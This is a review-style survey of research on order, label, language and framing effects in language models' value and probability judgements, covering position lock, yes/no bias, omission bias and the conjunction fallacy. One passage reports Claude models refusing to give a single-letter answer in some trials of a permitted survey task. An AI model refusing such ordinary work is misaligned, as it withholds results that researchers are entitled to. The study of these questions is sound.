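| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards telling, and towards the first option | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Always picks telling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

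The conflict rate separates a model that always picks the first option from one with no preference, although both average 50%. *GYROval* lists it among the few order checks that work for questions with no correct answer. It has to be read alongside the average, because the model that leans towards telling has the same conflict rate as the model with no preference. Measuring it also takes many questions or repeats, since a model with no preference will give matching answers half the time by chance.

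Averaging over questions can hide order effects too. When *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed the order of its answer options, the detailed results showed an effect, but a summary measure rose only from 0.570 to 0.584.

### Position lock in nine models

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that researchers can mistake this bias for neutrality in practice. They call it position lock when a model returns the same letter whatever the letter stands for. They wrote 18 dilemmas that no law or safety rule decided, each setting one value against another, such as candour against care or tradition against innovation. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times in Korean, with a single letter. Each side of a dilemma was labelled A in half the trials and B in the other half.

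To summarize how firmly a model takes sides, the researchers used an index called extremity. With $P_i$ as the share of trials in which the model chose a given side of dilemma $i$,

$$\text{extremity}=\frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}2\,\lvert P_i-0.5\rvert$$

The measure is 1 for a model that always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 for one that splits evenly on all of them. Researchers often read a low score as a sign that a model's values are mild or neutral. Won and colleagues also counted a dilemma as locked when the model chose the same letter most often under both labellings.

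| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The models that look most neutral are also the most locked. The correlation between the two columns is −0.986, but Won and colleagues point out that most of it follows from how extremity is calculated, because a locked dilemma averages near 50% and so adds almost nothing to the extremity score.

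Some locks would appear by luck. In 20 trials, a model with no preference has a 0.412 chance of choosing mostly A and the same chance of choosing mostly B, and otherwise it ties. Its majority letter will therefore match across the two labellings with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or in about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 locks are far more than that. Sonnet's 9 could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.12), but Opus's 11 are less likely to be (p ≈ 0.017).

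Because the test included nine models, a p-value of 0.017 for one of them is modest evidence by itself. The results on individual dilemmas are more convincing. On one that set fairness against the greatest overall benefit, Opus answered B in all 40 trials, which would almost never happen if it were choosing at random. Its counterbalanced score was exactly 50%, because each option was labeled B in half the trials.

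Opus and Sonnet had preferences on the dilemmas where they followed the content. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on the seven dilemmas without a lock and 0.17 on the other 11. Sonnet's figures were 0.87 and 0.09, on nine dilemmas each. These splits exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a dilemma is more likely to count as locked when the model has no preference.

### The effect of the access route

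Won and colleagues initially tested the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line client, which adds its own standing instructions (a system prompt) to whatever the user types. They then repeated the trials through the raw API, which sends text directly to the model, first without and then with reasoning before the answer. They had tested DeepSeek through a different client that left it little room to reason.

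| Model | Measure | Original client | API, no reasoning | API, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | no usable answers | 0.63 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 100% | no usable answers | 22% |

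For Opus and Sonnet, the largest reduction in locks came from leaving the client, with reasoning off before and after. Allowing reasoning then removed only three more locks from Opus and two from Sonnet. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned on just 127 of 720 prompts. For DeepSeek, the client and the reasoning changed together, so their effects can't be separated with these data.

The client's system prompt is a plausible cause. Adding a general system prompt for AI agents to the API changed the share of trials in which Opus took a given side by an average of 17 percentage points per dilemma, and Sonnet's by about 13. The added prompt did not reproduce the pattern seen in the client, whose own prompt is secret. The effect also depends on the client. GPT-5.5's answers shifted by less than one point between OpenAI's client and the API, but by 25 points through a third program.

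The access route also affected how often Opus refused to choose a letter, which it did in 74 of 720 trials through the API and never through the client. It sometimes explained that a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. Refusals can produce a false lock. In 26 of its 40 trials on one dilemma, Haiku gave replies like "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The software collecting the answers recorded a letter from the sentence as a choice, so the dilemma looked locked until the researchers corrected the rule for extracting letters.

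These results count against treating a model as indifferent when it picks the same letter in both orders, as *Utility Engineering* does by averaging over the orders. Opus and Sonnet gave the same letter on many dilemmas through one route but took sides more often through another. The second route may have helped create those preferences rather than uncover them, and Won and colleagues do not claim that any of the readings is the model's true value. They recommend reporting the share of locked dilemmas beside every extremity score and comparing it with the share expected by chance.

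By that standard, the evidence that locks persist in later models is weak. With reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 5 and three other Claude models were each locked on three or four of the 18 dilemmas, fewer than the six expected from a model with no preferences. The models may have no clear preference on those dilemmas. When Opus 5 answered in English, at most one dilemma was locked at any reasoning effort, and extremity never fell below 0.925.

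Given this bias, evidence that two models favor opposite sides of a dilemma is more reliable than evidence that one favors a side more strongly than the other. A model that always picks the same letter scores 50% on every dilemma, so it can't clearly favor either side. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 took opposite sides on ten of the 18 dilemmas, each by more than ten points from an even split, which a constant preference for one letter would not produce.

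### Prompt language

Translating the dilemmas into English also changed the models' choices. Won and colleagues repeated the trials with every model except DeepSeek, keeping the access route the same. The share of trials in which a model took a given side changed by an average of 15 to 26 points, depending on the model, and each model switched sides on two to six dilemmas. The average change was 22 points for GPT-5.5, whose choices had hardly changed between OpenAI's client and the API. Opus was more decided in English (extremity rose from 0.66 to 0.82), but GPT-5.5 was less so (it fell from 0.96 to 0.87).

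The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model reasons before it answers. With the same settings, Opus 4.8 reasoned on 562 of 720 English prompts and 150 of 717 Korean ones. Opus 5 reasoned more often in Korean than in English, but its settings differed between the two languages.

Larger questionnaires show similar shifts. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gave ten models 63 items from two standard values surveys in 11 languages. The prompt language changed the answers. Naming a country's cultural perspective moved them somewhat closer to that country's predominant values, but the models' own systematic bias remained. *GYROval* gave 11 models the same items in English and Russian and found that their ranking was largely stable, though scores could move by more than a fifth of the scale when conditions changed.

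A ranking that stays stable across two languages is weaker evidence when the options always appear in the same order. A model that favours the second option in both languages would score higher on most of *GYROval*'s items and keep its rank for that reason alone. The researchers plan to repeat the test on some of the models with the options in both orders.

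## Do models show framing effects like those in people?

The wording of a choice can matter, as can the order and labels of its options. The best-known example of a framing effect is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, published in 1981.

### Gains and losses

In the problem, a disease threatens to kill 600 people, and there are two possible programmes against it. One group of participants read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

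| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Share choosing the certain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Saves 200 people | Saves all 600 with probability 1/3, otherwise nobody | 72% |
| Losses | 400 people die | Nobody dies with probability 1/3, otherwise all 600 do | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, so the two rows describe the same pair of programmes. The wording still shifted the share of people choosing the certain programme by 50 percentage points. People mostly chose it when they read about lives saved, and mostly chose the gamble when they read about deaths.

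Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, describe a version with money that Kahneman and Tversky had published in 1979. In one question you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second. But if $w$ is what you already own and $u$ is the value you place on a total, both questions ask you to compare

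$$u(w+1500)\quad\text{with}\quad \tfrac12\,u(w+1000)+\tfrac12\,u(w+2000)$$

Someone who cares only about the final total should therefore choose the same way twice.

### Why a textbook problem is a weak test

Both problems appear in many textbooks and articles, usually with the typical human answers and an explanation of what is odd about them. A model may therefore give the human pattern because it is recalling those answers, or answer consistently because it has recognized the trick. We can't infer much from either result about how it would respond to an unfamiliar choice worded as a gain or a loss.

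Researchers can check whether a model is following familiar text by keeping the problem's structure and changing the story and the numbers. They can also make the two options clearly unequal. If the certain programme saves only 20 people while the risky one still saves 200 on average, most people would presumably gamble, so a model that keeps picking the certain programme is probably following the familiar text. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) used new material on a much larger scale, generating 30,000 tests to evaluate 20 models for 30 biases.

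New stories can't remove everything a model has absorbed from people. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that cognitive biases are pervasive in language itself. A model might treat "saves" and "die" differently because ordinary writers do. That would still be a real framing effect, and it would also show up in the model's advice on new problems.

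### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

Bini and colleagues asked 12 models questions from classic psychology experiments. They tested an older model, a newer small model and a newer large model from each of the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as judgements of probability. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or neither.

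| | Older model | Newer small model | Newer large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like answers to 6 preference questions (Claude) | 1 (Claude 2) | 3 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 4 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Rational answers to 10 belief questions (Gemini) | 2 (Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 5 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 10 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

Newer and larger models became more like people in their preferences and less like them in their beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes the preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find the statistically correct answer to questions about beliefs.

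Both trends could also appear in a model that simply knew the literature better. A textbook gives the right answer to a belief question, but a single preference choice often has no right answer, and the textbook reports what most people chose.

The trends probably aren't all recall, given the results of two less famous tasks. When models forecast a fluctuating series, GPT-4o and two other small models overestimated how long its movements would persist, as people do, while their larger counterparts were close to correct. When models invested based on price charts, the larger ones were more influenced by how visually striking a chart was, as people are. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and with only six preference questions, a difference between three and four human-like answers means little.

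Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor made its answers more rational on both kinds of question, though only modestly.

### "No" and doing nothing

Researchers can also reframe a moral dilemma by reversing the question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used this method in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* to compare GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people.

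They reported that the models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did. Most of the models also preferred to answer "no", which people did not. For example, suppose you hate your job but it helps many people. Someone who favours inaction answers "no" to "Do you quit?" and "yes" to "Do you stay?". Someone who favours "no" gives that answer to both questions, and so recommends staying in response to the first and quitting in response to the second.

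The strength of this work is its comparison with people, which included 285, 474 and 491 participants in three studies. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the figures for everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. Reversing the question produced an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

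A fourth study, described by Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, investigated the cause. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, but the version without chat training did not, nor did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training therefore seems to introduce the biases, at least in the one model family the researchers could test this way.

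### Separating the verdict, the word and its position

Researchers already had reason to distrust the format of such tests. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, makes a more specific objection to the finding about "no". When a question ends with "Answer ONLY with yes or no", a model might answer "no" because that is its verdict, because it favours the word, or because it favours the option printed last.

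Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, tested with different reasoning settings for a total of 23 configurations. The trials used 20 dilemmas, nearly all with story text from Cheung and colleagues. Each dilemma is a choice between an action that does more good overall and one that follows a moral rule. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

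The first step measures a model's stance without asking any yes/no questions. The model rates how acceptable each of the two courses of action is, on several scales and in several wordings. Its stance, θ, is the average rating of the first course minus that of the second, and ranges from −1 to 1. Equivalent versions of the rating task typically produced results that differed by 0.10 to 0.21, which is small enough to make θ a usable reference point.

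The second step swaps one verb. The model answers "Do you APPROVE…?" in some trials and "Do you OPPOSE…?" in others. Let $p_+$ be the probability that it backs the greater-good course when "yes" means backing it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. Then

$$z=p_++p_--1,\qquad b=p_+-p_-$$

Here $z$ estimates the model's stance and $b$ estimates its bias towards "yes". A model that always answers "no" never backs the course in the first case and always backs it in the second, so $b=-1$ and $z=0$.

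In the third step, half the prompts end with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". The bias measured with "yes" first then splits exactly into two parts:

$$b_{\text{yes first}}=\underbrace{\tfrac12\,(b_{\text{yes first}}-b_{\text{no first}})}_{\text{position}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,(b_{\text{yes first}}+b_{\text{no first}})}_{\text{word}}$$

Swapping the order of the two words reverses the effect of position but not the effect of the word. Because "no" also carries a negative verdict, the word effect could come from either the word itself or the verdict.

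The fourth step replaces the words with letters, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". Huang varied the verb, the meaning of each letter and the printed order independently, giving eight combinations. Averaging over them cancels any preference for a letter or a position and leaves the preference for giving an affirmative or a negative verdict.

| Model, reasoning off | Bias with "yes" first | Word part | Position part | Verdict, using letters |
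|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 leaned heavily towards "no", but when letters replaced the words, they showed no clear preference for rejecting things. Their bias was towards the word "no" and the option listed last. Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test but strongly favoured the affirmative answer when it responded with letters. The same happened when Huang used numerals or plus and minus signs.

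Luna's result is harder to interpret than the Claude results. The key to the letters in the prompt still contains the words "yes" and "no", so a preference for an affirmative verdict may partly be a preference for whichever letter is next to "yes". The result also depends on how Huang reversed the question. Luna's +0.42 came from changing one verb. When he instead rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, it fell to +0.13, which is not clearly different from zero.

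### When a small bias is misleading

A model can also appear unbiased because the dilemmas are easy for it. Huang models the choice as

$$p_\pm=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

where $m$ is how far the wording pushes the model and $s$ is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. For the word part of Haiku's bias, the fitted values are about $m=-0.42$ and $s=0.38$. On a dilemma where Haiku is evenly balanced (θ = 0), these values give $p_+=0.25$ and $p_-=0.75$, a bias of −0.50. Where it clearly favours one course (θ = 0.72), they give 0.69 and 0.95, a bias of only −0.26. The push is the same size in both cases.

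When $s$ is small enough, nearly every answer saturates and the bias almost disappears. This seems to have happened with Gemini 3 Flash, for which only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also showed little bias, but 17 of the dilemmas were close calls for it, so its result is much better evidence of robustness.

Huang also tested Haiku on ten other dilemmas, five of them new and about AI. The word part was −0.49, compared with −0.40 on the original set, and the position part hardly changed. So Haiku's bias does not depend on having seen the published dilemmas. However, the model used to predict these averages predicted results for individual dilemmas poorly.

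### How much of the earlier finding survives

Models, including newer ones, still contradict themselves when a question is reversed. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of Huang's 23 configurations still had at least one bias larger than 0.05. In all three models that Huang tested both ways, the lean towards "no" was stronger when the whole question was rewritten in the style of Cheung and colleagues than when only the verb was changed.

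Those rewritten pairs also allow the most direct check on the earlier finding. The next table uses Huang's figures to show the share of pairs in which a model answered "no" to both questions. Coin tosses would give that result 25% of the time.

| Model, reasoning off | Prompt ends "yes or no" | Prompt ends "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 79% |
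| GPT-5.6-Luna | 39% | 41% |

Printing "no" first removed most of Haiku's apparent negativity, a little of Sonnet's and none of Luna's. A study that always printed the words in one order would have reported the same bias for Haiku and Sonnet and misidentified its cause.

Huang's results contradict the idea that models in general are inclined to reject things. The largest biases towards "no" came from the word and its position, and some models leaned slightly the other way. Huang did not test the four models that Cheung and colleagues used, so we don't know what makes up their biases. He also did not give the balanced forms to people, so the finding that models are more easily swayed than people still rests on the earlier study, and nobody has split the human gap of 4.6 points into its parts.

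Reasoning before answering greatly reduced the bias in some models, moving Sonnet 4.5's from −0.91 to about −0.2. Luna's overall bias did not change, though its preference for affirmative verdicts fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Letting models answer in their own words avoids the yes/no format. In 97.5% of 23,035 free-text replies, two other models both found a clear decision, and they never disagreed about which course it favoured. The decisions also correlated well with the ratings from the first step (median 0.87 across configurations).

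Huang's design does not test the preference for inaction, and the main follow-up does not separate it from the preference for "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first question is whether you will have the friend do it. The second is whether you will stop the friend, who is already about to do it. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both cases, although the deer lives in the first and dies in the second.

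The models answered "no" twice in 6% to 55% of pairs, and larger models did so less often than smaller ones in the same family. The rate fell from 55% to 30% between the smaller and larger Gemma models, and from 49% to 11% between the two Llama models. But a model that always says "no" would score 100% here even if it had no preference for inaction. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in half the trials would distinguish such a preference from a tendency to say "no". The rates also overstate how common the pattern is, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories conflict. The average was about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all their valid ones.

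The altruism result from Cheung and colleagues is better evidence of a preference for inaction. Models chose to stay 99.25% of the time. If "yes" meant staying, as in 404 Media's example of the unpleasant job, a bias towards "no" would have made that choice less likely.

### Judging a claim and judging the person who makes it

Models can also give conflicting answers when they express a view and are then asked about a person who holds it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji repeated, on models, experiments in which people had contradicted themselves in this way.

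In one scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then is told that one of them, say the man, recently performed surgery, and estimates the chance again. It also estimates the share of male doctors and the share of male nurses who perform surgery. By Bayes' rule, this information should multiply the odds that he is the doctor by the first share divided by the second.

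GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 420 responses each, and both came close to this standard, as 294 people had done. The models were more rigid than people. In at least 99% of trials, they estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, so the person had to be a doctor, whatever the first estimate was.

Question order mattered here too. When Claude estimated the shares first, it then said in all 210 trials that the person who had operated was certainly the doctor. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%. The effect was larger in both models than in people. Estimating the shares first made Claude more consistent in this case, because its own estimate of zero implied certainty.

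In other experiments, the models judged a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way. People in the original studies had called such a person unintelligent, immoral and often sexist, despite making the same inference themselves. The models condemned the person more strongly than people did.

This inconsistency is weaker than answering "no" to both halves of a reversed question. Someone can think that an inference is correct and that saying it aloud shows poor character, because one question is about the inference and the other is about the person. Calling someone incompetent for an inference you have just made yourself is much harder to defend. A study of a model's values that used only one of the questions would miss the conflict between the model's estimate and its verdict on the person.

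## Do models commit the conjunction fallacy?

A model's estimates can also contradict one another when they don't concern anyone's character. The best-known example is the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone or B alone.

Tversky and Kahneman's standard example, from 1983, is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants judged whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second description. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can't be more probable.

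### The conjunction and disjunction rules

For any two events, probability theory requires

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le\min\{P(A),P(B)\},\qquad P(A\text{ or }B)\ge\max\{P(A),P(B)\}$$

The disjunction fallacy breaks the rule on the right, by judging "A or B" less probable than A or than B.

Both fallacies can be single or double. Suppose someone thinks Linda is a feminist with probability 70% and a bank teller with probability 10%. Giving "feminist and bank teller" 20% is a single fallacy, because 20% exceeds only the bank teller figure. Giving it 75% is a double fallacy, because 75% exceeds both figures.

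Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make the error because Linda's description resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. In the quantum account, the error comes from the order in which people consider the two traits. Some participants may also have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" lowered the error rate, but only to 57%. Asking how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, lowered it to about 20%.

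### Does unfamiliar wording bring the error back?

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) summarizes studies in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often broke the conjunction or disjunction rule, sometimes doing worse than people, while GPT-4 did so less often. The improvement might have come from better reasoning or from training on text about the Linda problem.

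Models do worse on well-known problems when the wording is disguised. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models on probability exercises. Average accuracy was 0.96 on standard exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Accuracy fell by more than 20% when disguised versions replaced the familiar wording. The exercises covered probability in general, so these figures don't show how often models commit the conjunction fallacy.

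The clearest failure on a disguised Linda problem comes from Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each, but writes no text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the original problem 500 times, and it answered correctly every time. They then gave it an edited version that still compared an occupation with the same occupation plus membership of an activist group. Jev answered incorrectly all 500 times, giving the correct option an average probability below 3%.

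Repeating one prompt 500 times provides little evidence about other prompts, so the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev chose the impossible answer in 54% of responses. It was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine. Accuracy also depended on option order, averaging 40% when the conjunction came first and 52% when it came second. In two scenarios, reversing the options changed accuracy from 0% to 100%. Jev is built for fast decisions, so a model that reasons in writing might do much better.

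Remembering the Linda problem can also mislead a model when the question has been changed to remove the trick. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. The paper presents a response by OpenAI's o1 to the conjunction problem as an example of "reasoning delirium", though a single response can't show how common such confusion is.

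### Seeing only one of the two statements

Presenting both statements together lets a model detect that one contains the other. Some researchers prevent this by showing each respondent only one statement.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 2,058 Americans and on a simulated "twin" of each, made by prompting GPT-4.1-mini with that person's answers to hundreds of other questions. Some rated how probable it was that Linda was a bank teller, and others rated how probable it was that she was a feminist bank teller. Both the people and the twins gave the feminist bank teller the higher average rating. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the test with six other models, and all six showed the effect.

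The twins had instructions to answer as a particular person, so they may have been imitating a human error. But Zhang and Ma's six models each reproduced only 5 to 11 of the 16 effects in the human data, and the Linda effect was one of only two that all six models fully reproduced.

No single twin contradicted itself, because none rated both statements. The contradiction appears only when a researcher compares sessions. Using a fresh session for each question prevents question-order effects, but it also removes a cue that could help a model keep its answers consistent.

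### GPT-5 and 553 people

Imannezhad and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between a model and people. Their human data come from an experiment that Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos and others ran shortly before the 2020 American presidential election. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states. One group considered Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and another Georgia, Montana and Nevada.

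Everyone made 78 judgements. The first six were about one candidate winning one state. The other 72 combined two states: 12 conjunctions ("Biden wins Ohio and Missouri"), 12 disjunctions and 12 conditional questions ("Biden wins Michigan given Trump wins Missouri"), each in two word orders.

Imannezhad and colleagues matched 553 of these participants with GPT-5 personas. Each persona was one sentence giving the participant's age, gender, education and state. The model received the original instructions, which asked for first impressions and told respondents to answer as if the result were still unknown. When answering each new question, it could see only the opening messages and its seven most recent question-answer pairs, a rough stand-in for human working memory.

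| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgements with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunction judgements with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error in the total for two candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average error in the total for all four outcomes in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
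| Correlation between conjunction and disjunction fallacies | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Double conjunction fallacies therefore made up more than a fifth of all human conjunction judgements and about one in a thousand of GPT-5's.

The two rows on totals test complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes covering every possibility must add up to 100%. If Trump has a 60% chance in Ohio, Biden should have 40%. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, and people's totals for these were off by 125 points on average. A total can't fall more than 100 points short, so many people must have given totals above 200%.

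### Why GPT-5's errors look so orderly

The memory window may explain some of GPT-5's near-perfect totals. The six single-state questions came first, so their answers all fit within the window of seven. When the model estimated Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, its earlier answer was still in the window, and it could subtract that number from 100. People also answered these questions in one block and still missed by about 25 points, so having the earlier answers available doesn't guarantee consistent totals.

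The window made it harder for GPT-5 to keep its conjunction estimates consistent with its earlier answers. By the eighth two-state question, all the single-state answers had dropped out of the window, so GPT-5 answered 65 of the 72 two-state questions without them. Some of its fallacies may be small mismatches between a new estimate and an old one that was no longer in the window. Imannezhad and colleagues did not vary the length of the window, which would test this.

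Small mismatches would also produce very few double fallacies. The reported gaps between the candidates imply that GPT-5's estimates of Trump's chances were about 91% in Missouri and 30% in Michigan. An estimate of 32% for Trump winning both would be a single fallacy because it exceeds only the Michigan estimate, while a double fallacy would need an estimate above 91%.

The correlation of 0.97 has a possible arithmetical explanation. Suppose the model's estimates obey the usual formula for "or":

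$$P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)$$

Rearranging gives

$$P(A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A\text{ and }B)-P(B)$$

The left side is the amount by which "A or B" falls below A, and the right side is the amount by which "A and B" exceeds B. Every conjunction fallacy then comes with a disjunction fallacy of the same size. With 90% for A, 30% for B and 35% for both, the formula gives 85% for "A or B", and each rule is broken by 5 points. GPT-5's totals were almost always right, so its estimates may well have nearly fit this formula. People's totals were far off, so their two fallacies would differ in size.

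Imannezhad and colleagues infer that both errors share a common mechanism, and they compare the pattern to an early quantum model that allows only single fallacies. They caution that the correlation could result from GPT-5's low error rates.

### How far the GPT-5 result generalizes

The result covers one model and one subject. The personas' age, gender and education had no clear overall effect on how often GPT-5 made either error, but which three states it considered had a strong effect. The 553 sessions were therefore more like repeats by one respondent than a sample of 553 different respondents, and the fallacy rate might change with another set of events.

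Knowledge of the 2020 result doesn't explain GPT-5's low fallacy rates. Simply reporting the results would have made its answers consistent, but GPT-5 gave Trump a lead of about 10 points in Georgia, which Biden won. The researchers also ran 100 personas on the 2028 election with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, and conjunction fallacies fell to 12.9% and disjunction fallacies to 14.7%.

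A more serious limitation is that the instructions asked for intuitive answers, but GPT-5 ran at its default setting, which allows a medium amount of reasoning before each reply. The comparison may therefore be between people's quick guesses and a model's calculations. Testing GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, or giving people time to check their answers, would show how much of the gap is due to this difference in reasoning.

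Each pair of states appeared in both word orders, so the data could also show an order effect, such as a different probability for "Ohio and Missouri" than for "Missouri and Ohio". Imannezhad and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Likelihood judgements with no fixed answer

A model can obey every rule of probability and still hold beliefs very different from people's. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) compared people's beliefs with models' using ProbCOPA, a set of 210 everyday inferences. For example, raters judged how likely it was that traffic was worse than usual, given an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times.

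The models' ratings agreed with people's for very likely and very unlikely inferences, but were rarely near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 gave middle ratings most often. For inferences that people rated as moderately likely, the models' typical ratings differed from the human ones. Noise in the human data probably doesn't explain this difference, because when new participants rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings correlated with the originals at 0.98.

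The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on all 210 inferences. This lower variation is weaker evidence of a difference in judgement, because each model is a single respondent. Personas had little effect on the variation, and raising the randomness of sampling often produced gibberish before the ratings varied as much as people's. More reasoning effort never significantly changed a model's median rating on the 30 inferences tested this way.

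ProbCOPA contains no conjunctions, so it can't show whether models commit the fallacy. Its results do suggest testing conjunctions of two events that each seem moderately likely, because models and people differ most on judgements of moderate likelihood, and these leave room for error in either direction.

### Is there a counterpart in preferences?

All these experiments concern beliefs. For preferences, the closest equivalent is valuing a package less than one of its parts. The inequality is reversed because adding a condition can't make an event more probable, whereas adding something desirable shouldn't make a package less valuable.

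Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, ran a test of this kind on six models. They adapted a water-quality survey in which households vote on whether to pay an annual tax for cleaner rivers. Each model advised a household on how to vote at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000. They took a policy's value to be the first tax level at which fewer than half the votes were yes. Some policies improved only the local watershed, and others made the same improvement across a region that included the watershed and was about 25 times larger.

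Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the local watershed alone in five of eight comparisons. Each tax level had only ten votes, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. A second analysis, which fitted a curve to the votes, found one statistically significant reversal. For a household earning $35,000, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied a value of $919 a year for the region and $1,620 for the local watershed alone.

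The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that could be scored. But their fitted values don't always rise with the size of the area, and neither do people's. The table shows the fitted values in dollars a year, for people and for Sonnet 5 advising a household earning $75,000. The survey rates water from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded).

| Improvement | People, local | People, region | Sonnet 5, local | Sonnet 5, region |
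|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every area improves by one level | 316 | 300 | 1,155 | 1,463 |
| Every area reaches at least Level 2 | 492 | 463 | 1,808 | 1,753 |
| Every area reaches at least Level 3 | 217 | 207 | 1,220 | 1,058 |

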